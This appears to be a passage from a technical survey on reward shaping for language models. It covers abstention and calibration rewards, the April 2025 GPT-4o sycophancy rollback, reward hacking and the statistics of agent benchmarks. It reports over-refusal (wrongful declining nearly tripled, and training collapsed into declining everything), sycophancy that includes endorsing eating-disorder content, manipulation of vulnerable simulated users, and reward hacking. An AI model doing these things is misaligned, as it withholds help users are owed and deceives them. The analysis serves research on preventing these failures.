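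Declining also has drawbacks. If a customer who gets no answer has to wait half an hour on the phone, the reward for declining might be −1 instead of 0. With $c = 3$, that lowers the threshold for answering from 75% to 50%. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) defines the reward for declining as the value of whatever happens next, such as a handover to someone else.

### Declining when the documents lack the answer

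In many companies, an assistant should answer only from the documents it has been given, even if it thinks it knows better. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that they often answered when the documents gave no support, despite instructions to decline. They then trained one of them, LLaMA-3.2-3B, with a method they call Reward Shaping for Refusal and Reasoning. It uses PPO and the reward

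$$R = R_{\text{rel}} + 0.8\,R_{\text{align}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{fmt}}$$

- $R_{\text{rel}}$ is the relevance of the model's written reasoning to the question, minus the relevance of the most relevant single document. A ranking model scores both, so the reasoning earns a positive reward only if it beats every document, for instance by combining several.
- $R_{\text{align}}$ is a reward model's score for fluency and general quality.
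- $R_{\text{correct}}$ adds points for a correct response and subtracts the same number for an incorrect one. The number rises from 3 to 7 during training.
- $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the output follows the required format and −1 if it doesn't.

Training also includes a 2-point penalty for output that never ends properly and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Unlike the shopping assistant's quality bonus, the relevance reward doesn't depend on a correct answer.

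Declining to answer counts as correct when the team has removed the supporting documents and as an error when they are present, so it has no reward level of its own here. The table gives averages over four question sets.

| Measure | Untrained | Without relevance reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly declined, no supporting documents | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Right answers, supporting documents only | 43.1% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
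| Right answers, irrelevant documents added | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |
| Wrongly declined, supporting documents only | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |

The middle column shows the only ablation. The relevance reward improved every other measure but lowered correct refusals by about 4 points, perhaps because a response that declines to answer contains little relevant reasoning.

Even so, training nearly tripled the rate of wrongful refusals. The scoring probably encourages this, because it penalizes inventing an answer and wrongly declining equally. Suppose the model estimates a 60% chance that the documents contain the answer, and a 60% chance of finding it if they do. Answering is then correct 36% of the time and declining 40%, so declining earns a higher expected reward even though the documents probably contain the answer.

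The worst case is StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated reasoning steps. The paper reports 86% wrongful refusals and 34.5% right answers when irrelevant documents are added. These can't both be shares of all the questions, so the refusal rates in that condition are hard to interpret. Rajapakse and de Rijke regard the added caution as an intentional trade-off for high-stakes uses.

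A refusal is more useful if it tells the user what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for declining unanswerable questions and a further reward for correctly identifying the missing information.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and declining, a model can always answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward this with the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. Let $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

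$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[R] &= p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 \\ &= p^2 - (q-p)^2\end{aligned}$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance and negative otherwise, so the model maximises its reward by stating the true chance. It then earns $p^2$, which is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right.

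Some other scores that reward honest confidence would fail the second test. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right earns −0.23 on average. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model would get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs to answer. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. If answers given with 90% confidence are right half the time, the gap is 0.40.

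| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Sparse reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Sparse reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Brier-score reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The improvement came mainly from the reward, since the same prompt to reflect on uncertainty lowered the sparse-reward model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar tests, though, even the model trained with the Brier score was off by 21 points on average.

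A model needs more than good calibration to decide which questions to decline. A model that gave 62% confidence to every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA, but its confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its average squared error would be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model, so training left most of the uncertainty about individual answers. Between a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the trained model gives the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time.

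Stated confidence has a practical advantage over TruthRL's reward because a developer can set or change the threshold for declining without retraining the model. For example, the model could decline when its confidence is below 50% for film trivia and below 90% for questions about medication.

### When training ends in declining everything

Two teams found in 2026 that a reward for declining can fail badly even when its threshold is sensible. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions and tracked how it handled 500 easy questions outside the training set. The model was right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer these questions, but within ten training updates its median chance of choosing to answer them fell from essentially 100% to under 1%.

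The hard questions caused this. If a model is right half the time overall and $c = 3$, answering everything loses 1 point per question on average, so the first updates make all answers less likely, including answers to easy questions, because the same weights determine whether the model answers either kind. When the team removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

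Recovery is slow because the size of each update depends on how often the model still answers. If it almost never answers, the rollouts contain hardly any right answers to reinforce. Che and colleagues prove that the pull back towards the original model, which comes from the penalty for drifting away from it, shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile the average reward climbs from negative values towards 0, so the training curve looks like progress. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted more than 6,000 updates before the model began answering again, whereas the airline agents trained for at most 480 updates.

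These experiments forced the model to choose between answering and declining with its first token, so collapse may be less abrupt when the model can reason first. TruthRL's training didn't collapse, probably in part because Llama was right slightly more often than wrong on CRAG with documents, so answering every question didn't lose points. Answering every question probably did lose points under the rule-based check, which would explain the model that declined 96% of questions.

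GRPO causes another problem when $c$ isn't 1. Suppose three of four rollouts decline and the fourth is wrong. The wrong answer's advantage is −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 3, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the fourth rollout is right instead, its advantage is +1.73. Once most rollouts decline, the threshold for answering is therefore 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose. TruthRL was also unaffected by this problem, since its intended threshold was already 50%.

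Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, and applying the confidence threshold for declining only when the model is in use. They also recommend giving correctness a weight above the 1 used by Damani and colleagues. With a weight of 1, a model that honestly states its chance $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $p^2$. This changes little when $p$ is near 0, so raising the chance of success on a hard question from 5% to 10% adds less than 0.01.

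Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, keep declining as an action and change what training maximises. They pay 1 for success, $f$ for declining and 0 for an error, which puts the threshold at $f$. In a maze with an easy safe exit, GRPO with $f = 0.4$ soon produced an agent that always took the exit. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

$$(1-f)\log p_S + f\log(1-p_E)$$

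where $p_S$ is the chance of success and $p_E$ the chance of an error. The logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so a model that has stopped trying gets a strong push to start again. The price is that the new objective no longer favours declining outright below the threshold. If a model would be right half the time and $f = 0.8$, the ordinary reward is highest when it always declines, but this objective is highest when it answers 40% of the time.

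The team trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with five levels of $f$, each signalled by a phrase in the prompt. On AIME, switching from the phrase that asked for a guess every time to the most cautious phrase cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 points. The model was right on at most 21% of these problems when asked to guess, so it must have declined nearly three quarters of them in the cautious setting. It also gave more right answers at the same error rate than a model trained with the Brier-score reward and a threshold. This result counts against Che and colleagues' advice, although they had compared stated confidence only with ordinary training.

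A confidence score for one final answer is also less useful to an agent that has to act repeatedly. Arora and colleagues tested this with Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game and the agent can play safe by finishing its turns without clearing the board. A reward of 0.5 for a safe but unfinished game cut the share of games lost to a mine from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised the share won from 67.4% to 77.4%. The team suspects that careful play led to positions that were easier to finish. With a reward of 0.25, the agent won 66.0% of games, no more than it did with no reward for a safe finish. The team hasn't yet tried the method on long agent tasks, where it can be difficult to decide what counts as a safe way to stop.

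## ChatGPT in April 2025: user ratings as an extra reward

People don't always give their best ratings to the most accurate reply, so a reward based on user ratings can teach a model to flatter. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, praising users and endorsing what they said whether or not they were right. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

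### What changed and what users saw

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI was already combining rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. Neither post gives the formula or weights used to combine the rewards.

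OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and complaints about flattery soon followed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that ChatGPT told one user that a joke business proposal, a "soggy cereal cafe", had potential. Other replies were more dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who asked for them while posing as someone with an eating disorder.

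By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because that would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

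### How the order of two replies flips

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an invented example of how this could happen, a user describes the cereal cafe, and the model can write either an accurate reply that explains why few people would come or a flattering one that praises the idea. The primary reward gives the accurate reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while a model that predicts user ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If ratings have weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the accurate reply earns $0.8 - 0.5w$ and the flattering one earns $0.5 + 0.4w$, so the flattering reply earns more when $w$ is above $1/3$.

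Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for where such training ends up if it runs to completion with a penalty for drifting from the original model:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's probability of writing reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is pushed towards high rewards. The last column of the table applies this formula with $\beta = 10$ to a model that originally flatters 20% of the time.

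| Weight on user ratings | Accurate reply | Flattering reply | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 53% |

Raising the weight on ratings from 0 to 0.2 would look harmless, since the trained model would still flatter users less than the original did. Two such changes together would make it flatter them more than the original did. This may be what OpenAI means when it says that changes that looked beneficial individually may have made the model more sycophantic in combination.

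The weight $w$ on user ratings above which a flattering reply outscores an accurate one depends on the question. If the accurate reply leads by $D$ on the primary reward and the flattering one leads by $U$ on ratings, their scores are equal at $w = D/(D+U)$. When the primary reward barely distinguishes the replies, say with $D = 0.1$ and $U = 0.6$, this weight is about 14%. Questions about business ideas and personal decisions are therefore probably more vulnerable than arithmetic questions.

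GRPO would make the flip abrupt. In a group with two replies of each kind, each accurate reply gets an advantage of +1 when the weight is 0.3 and −1 when it is 0.4, however small the difference in reward between the two kinds. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used.

A reward can favor agreement even without thumbs ratings. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. They scored these replies with public reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of replies. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When the team had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

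### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI added the ratings reward and the updated model flattered people, but OpenAI's explanation of the link is tentative. In its May post, OpenAI called the explanation an "early assessment" and said that each of the changes "may have played a part". It also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the ratings reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the reward caused.

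OpenAI was blunter in its April post, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's teams concluded the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users liked, but they don't describe a test that isolated it. The March version was also sycophantic, which suggests that the April reward wasn't the only cause. It's also unclear how new the use of ratings was, since OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of its training.

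A Meta experiment gives better evidence on what user ratings do as a reward, because the team changed only the weight given to the ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would get a heart reaction, as about one message in a thousand does. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same and varying the weight for predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

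| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model learned to say goodbye and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight on this reward sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. This is a clear example of the problem described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), which warns that every added shaping component gives a model something new to exploit.

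The experiment can't confirm OpenAI's explanation because it didn't measure whether the model agreed with false claims. But it shows that a modest weight on user reactions can noticeably change a model's manner and make it less helpful. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, a gate like the shopping assistant's.

### Why the tests before release looked good

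OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model, also looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the new model's replies and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because of the user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

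None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although its guidelines discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because its measures included thumbs ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to get good ones. A high score therefore showed that the training had worked, but was only weak evidence that the replies were better.

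Averages over users can also hide serious harm to a few of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

### Sycophancy in later models

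After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned trials with volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, which release testing had not covered in May.

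GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's own measurements. On prompts that could elicit sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying ones. These figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the improvement but raises the concern that training against obvious flattery will eventually produce flattery that users don't notice.

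Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it warmer. According to a company statement quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. But the commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo calling for 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

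*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models as of September 2026, on 60 standard messages that each described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. The result is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because a model can stop calling bad ideas brilliant and still give mostly supporting arguments.

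The same researchers also found that participants rated a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This counts against the idea that user ratings always push towards more flattery. But the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and participants rated whole conversations after making a decision, whereas a thumbs-up is a voluntary reaction to a single reply.

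### Making very high scores stop paying

Reward models trained on human comparisons have another weakness. A model that trains against one for long enough often finds replies that score very highly and are no good. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, show a model that was asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace and produced a meaningless string of technical and poetic words. Their remedy changes how much a high score is worth:

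$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the new reply, and $r_{\text{ref}}^{m}$ is its score for one of $M$ reference replies that the language model wrote before this training. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into the predicted chance that a person would prefer the new reply to the reference. The team used ten references by default, but one worked about as well.

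A reply that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. A lead of 2 points raises the reward to 0.88, a lead of 4 to 0.98 and a lead of 8 to 0.9997. The first 2 points add 0.38, while going from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02. These smaller gains at large leads fit the reward model's reliability, because its predicted preferences tracked a separate judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, a lead of 1.4 points, and then became less accurate.

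The team trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, using PPO. The table gives win rates against the same model before reinforcement learning, judged by DeepSeek-V3 and corrected for length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0% |
| Score rescaled between its lowest and highest values so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the reference | 70.8% |

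The contrast with the raw score depends partly on timing, because the table compares the models at the end of one pass through the data, after the model trained on the raw score had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best version reached during training. It mainly gives developers more time to stop training and still have a good model. The drift penalty in these runs was also very weak, and in another test a stronger penalty reduced the problem without any reshaping.

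The sigmoid helped less with GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either reward and finished slightly higher with the raw score (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%). Fu and colleagues attribute the difference between PPO and GRPO to very large rewards disrupting PPO's second network, which GRPO doesn't have.

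GRPO's division by the standard deviation also undoes some of the flattening, so the sigmoid weakens the incentive for very high scores without removing it. If four replies lead the reference by 4, 5, 6 and 8 points, the best one has an advantage of 1.52 under the raw score. After the sigmoid, its reward is only 0.002 above that of the next reply, but its advantage is still 0.96.

### A learned addition to the score

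Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a learned term instead. The method is called MeRLa, and its reward is

$$\hat{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{base}}(x,y) + \alpha\,\Phi(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{base}}$ is the reward model's score and $\alpha$ is 0.3. A small network computes $\Phi$ from a frozen model's internal representations of the prompt and the reply. Chu first trains the network on 64 kinds of task so that the total reward ranks preferred replies above rejected ones, then freezes it for reinforcement learning.

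With GRPO and Llama-3-8B, MeRLa raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3% to 90.8%. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 44.5% to 53.4%. These results are averages over three runs.

Chu says part of MeRLa's appeal is a guarantee that the added term leaves the best policy unchanged, because training pushes $\Phi$ towards a sum of changes in potential. But the proof omits the condition, explained in the first section, that the final potential must be zero. It treats the finished reply's potential as independent of the policy, although the model chooses that reply. If the final potential were zero, the term would cancel out under GRPO and couldn't have improved anything. MeRLa's gains must therefore come from changing which replies score highest, so $\Phi$ works like a second reward model.

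### When people prefer the wrong reply

The sigmoid can't correct a reward that ranks flattery above accuracy, because it rises with the score and so never changes the order of two replies. In the cereal example with a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply still comes first after the sigmoid, and a GRPO group with two replies of each kind has the same advantages as before. Capping only the ratings doesn't solve this either, because the ratings in the example never exceed 1 and the order still flips.

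MeRLa's network can change the order, but it learns the order from human preferences. If people preferred the flattering replies in its training data, it learns to reward flattery. Predicting users' reactions more accurately wouldn't help. Meta's predictions of heart reactions correlated at 0.95 with the real rates across ten earlier versions of its chatbot, and training on them still taught the model to say goodbye too often.

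Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for replies that agree with a user who is wrong. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the cereal example with a weight of 0.5, this penalty is 0.15, equal to the flattering reply's lead in reward. It returns flattery to the original 20% but no lower. They haven't yet tested this minimal penalty in training. Using it also requires a developer to know which users are wrong and to detect agreement reliably, even when a reply only hints at it. A model can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

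## How the gains were measured, and against which baselines

Outsiders can't tell how much of ChatGPT's flattery came from the ratings reward. Most of the other cases have a milder version of this problem. The agent improved during training, but the evidence doesn't always show that reward shaping was the reason.

### Which comparisons each case supplies

Comparing a trained agent with the untrained model shows whether the training worked as a whole. Including a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning in the comparison shows how much of the gain came from imitating good examples. To find out what the shaping added, developers have to repeat the same training with a sparse reward, using as much compute and as many attempts to tune the settings as they did for the shaped run.

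| Case | Untrained model | Fine-tuning alone | Same training, sparse reward | Equal compute and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice agent | Yes | No | No success rate | No |
| Airline agent | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Retail agent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for one update |
| Shopping assistant | Yes | Yes | No, an ungated reward instead | Not stated |
| CollabLLM | Yes, also with a prompt | Yes | No, single-reply rewards instead | Not stated |
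| UserRL | 4B model only | No | No, other shaped versions instead | Not stated |
| TruthRL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same algorithm |
| ChatGPT update | Previous version | No | No | No |

Fine-tuning alone can be a strong baseline. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) at PayPal fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the same model used for the shopping assistant. They used 157 simulated payment and shopping scenarios for training and tested the model ten times on each of 51 others. Before fine-tuning, the model completed 65.6% of the test conversations. This rose to 67.1% after fine-tuning on its own successful conversations and to 77.3% after fine-tuning on GPT-5's. On conversations of five or more turns, fine-tuning on GPT-5's examples raised completion from 42.8% to 69.4%. The overall gain from GPT-5's examples was 11.7 points without any reward shaping,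 about the same as the large airline agent's 11.5.

In the same comparison for CollabLLM, training with the reward produced larger gains than imitation alone. Wu and colleagues report that a version trained only to imitate high-scoring conversations beat the prompted model by 0.2 BLEU points on documents, 0.7 percentage points on code and 1.0 on mathematics. The version trained further with the reward, using online DPO, beat the prompted model by 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points respectively.

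Equal compute is hard to define because a comparison can match either the number of rollouts or the number of groups that carry a learning signal. In *SpeechGym*, 16% of groups carried a signal under the outcome reward, and nearly all did with per-turn rewards. With equal rollouts, the outcome-reward version therefore learns from about a sixth as many groups, and it would need about six times as many rollouts to match the per-turn version. Fan and colleagues found that generating conversations took most of the training time, so equal rollouts is the fairer rule for them. Shaping can also require extra compute. CollabLLM may simulate six further exchanges to score one reply, and an equal-compute baseline could use that compute for more practice conversations.

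Unequal tuning is easy to overlook when comparing rewards. Modecrua and colleagues trained their small model in three runs with recalibrated rewards but only one with a sparse reward. Even if the two rewards were equally good, the best of three runs would usually beat a single run.

### Why beating a bigger model says little

Several of these papers emphasise that a small trained agent outscored a much larger general model. Modecrua and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter agent scored 66.7% after training, compared with 49.4% for GPT-4.1 and 42.8% for GPT-4o. The same model scored 63.8% before training, so it already had about 14 points of its 17-point lead over GPT-4.1.

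The shopping assistant's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2-reasoner has a similar explanation. Fine-tuning on 480 examples had already brought the assistant to 60.4%, close to DeepSeek's 62.1%, and an agent trained to produce the required product cards should beat one that wasn't under almost any sensible reward. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training for the task matters more than size, and they may well be right. Comparing the assistant with a larger model can help a buyer choose a system, but judging a reward requires changing it while keeping the model the same.

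### How large a gain has to be

The small airline agent went from 63.8% to 66.7%, a gain of 2.9 points. If the 200 test conversations were independent, the standard error of the second figure would be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.667 \times 0.333}{200}} \approx 0.033$$

or 3.3 points. The untrained model's score has about the same error, which makes the error of the difference 4.8 points. A 95% interval for the gain then runs from about −6 to +12. Each model would need a little over 2,000 independent conversations before a gain of 2.9 points amounted to two standard errors.

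In Modecrua and colleagues' comparison across domains, what appears to be the same saved copy of the small agent scores 69.3% on airline tasks, 2.6 points above its score in their main results. They don't explain the difference, which is nearly as large as the gain.

The 200 conversations aren't independent, either, because they consist of four attempts at each of 50 tasks. If an agent always solves a task, the second, third and fourth attempts add nothing. Let $p_j$ be the agent's chance of success on task $j$. With $m$ tasks and $r$ attempts at each, the error for tasks of this kind in general is

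$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(p_j)}{m} + \frac{\text{mean of } p_j(1-p_j)}{m\,r}}$$

Take an agent that always solves half the tasks and has a 39% chance on each of the others, for an average of 69.5%. The formula gives an error of 5.0 points, while the simple one gives 3.3. More attempts shrink only the second term, so even with unlimited attempts at the same 50 tasks the error would still be 4.3 points. Only more tasks can reduce it further. (For someone who cares about these 50 tasks and no others, the first term drops out and the error is 2.4 points.)

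Pairing the results by task makes the comparison somewhat more precise without extra runs. Suppose two agents each attempt the same 50 tasks once. Both solve 30 and both fail 12, while agent A alone solves seven more and agent B alone solves one. If the results are treated as two separate samples, a difference as large as 74% against 62% would arise by chance about one time in five. But the 42 tasks on which the agents agree provide no evidence about which is better. If the agents were equally good, each of the other eight tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as lopsided as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time.

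Paired comparisons work best when both agents are tested in the same session. When Zhou and colleagues retested the retail agents, scores changed by as much as 16 points. Scores also changed on retesting in the function-calling benchmark BFCL, where the user's messages are fixed, so erratic behavior by the simulated customer may have contributed to the retail changes but can't explain those on BFCL. The success rates of the same trained copies changed by between −5 and +4 points on BFCL, about as much as the effect the team was trying to measure.

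### Luck in training

Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different agents. This is another source of noise, and more test conversations don't reduce it. The retail experiment repeated the comparison between graded and sparse rewards five times, which shows how much such agents can differ.

| Seed | Sparse | Graded, even | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.541 | −0.004 |
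| 2 | 0.447 | 0.504 | +0.057 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.605 | +0.066 |
| 4 | 0.439 | 0.608 | +0.169 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.556 | +0.107 |

Partial credit appeared to make no difference with the first seed and to add 17 points with the fourth. The voice, airline, shopping and UserRL results each rest on one reported training run per version, so any of them could understate or overstate the gain by chance.

Reporting the best score from several checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training, biases the result upward. Suppose a run yields five equally good checkpoints and a team tests each with an error of 3.3 points. On average, the highest score will be 3.9 points too high, and the highest and lowest will be nearly 8 points apart. The small airline agent's reported range, 59.1% to 66.7%, is 7.6 points wide. Modecrua and colleagues don't say how many tests produced it, but with about five, the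 whole range could be noise around a true rate of 63%, slightly below the untrained model's score. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of tasks and running the final test once avoids this bias.

The large airline agent's 11.5-point gain over its starting point is about 2.4 standard errors if conversations are independent. The gain is probably real, but most of it came with the sparse reward, as explained in the airline section.

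### What pass^4 says about consistency

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly made their assistant more stable, citing the rise in pass^4 from 18.3% to 34.2%. But pass^4 also rises when an agent succeeds more often on average. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, pass^4 would equal the average success rate raised to the fourth power. The table applies this formula.

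| Agent | Average success | Fourth power of average | Reported pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, fine-tuned only | 60.4% | 13.3% | 18.3% |
| Shopping, after reinforcement learning | 75.2% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.2 on the shopping test | 75.9% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning off | 66.9% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Airline, first per-turn scale | 54.0% | 8.5% | 28% |
| Airline, sparse reward (better run) | 68.0% | 21.4% | 44% |
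| Airline, recalibrated rewards | 69.5% | 23.3% | 53% |

The shopping assistant's higher average accuracy is enough to explain its gain in pass^4. By the fourth-power rule, pass^4 should have risen by 18.7 points, and it rose by 15.9. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off had an average accuracy about 8 points lower than the assistant's, but it answered slightly more queries correctly all four times.

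Cheng and colleagues note that the standard deviation of the quality score across four test runs fell from 0.061 after fine-tuning to 0.010 after reinforcement learning. The untrained model's standard deviation was also 0.010, so reinforcement learning only undid the instability that appeared after fine-tuning. With only four runs, these estimates are also very imprecise.

The airline figures are much higher than the rule predicts, and uneven difficulty can explain that. The invented agent, which always solves half the tasks and has a 39% chance on the rest, has a pass^4 of 51%. If it had the same average success rate but an equal chance on every task, its pass^4 would be 23%. Apart from sampling noise, pass^4 is never lower than the fourth power of the average, and it rises as the agent's failures cluster on particular tasks.

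The pass^4 figures also depend on how the agent picks its words. Modecrua and colleagues tested with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Given the same messages, it gives essentially the same replies, so most of the variation between attempts must come from the simulated customer. This pushes the chance of success on each task towards 0 or 1. In the extreme case, every attempt at a task ends the same way and pass^4 equals the average, 69.5%. Cheng and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 1, which makes replies much more random. We therefore can't tell from the two pass^4 figures which agent is more dependable.

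The airline project used the same decoding throughout, and recalibration raised the average by 1.5 points over the better sparse run and pass^4 by 9. The pass^4 figures are too uncertain to confirm the gain in consistency that this pattern suggests, because each has a standard error of about 7 points on 50 tasks, and 53% isn't a possible score on that test. Counts of the tasks each agent solved zero, one, two, three or four times would help settle this. Modecrua and colleagues promise per-task results in a later version of the paper.

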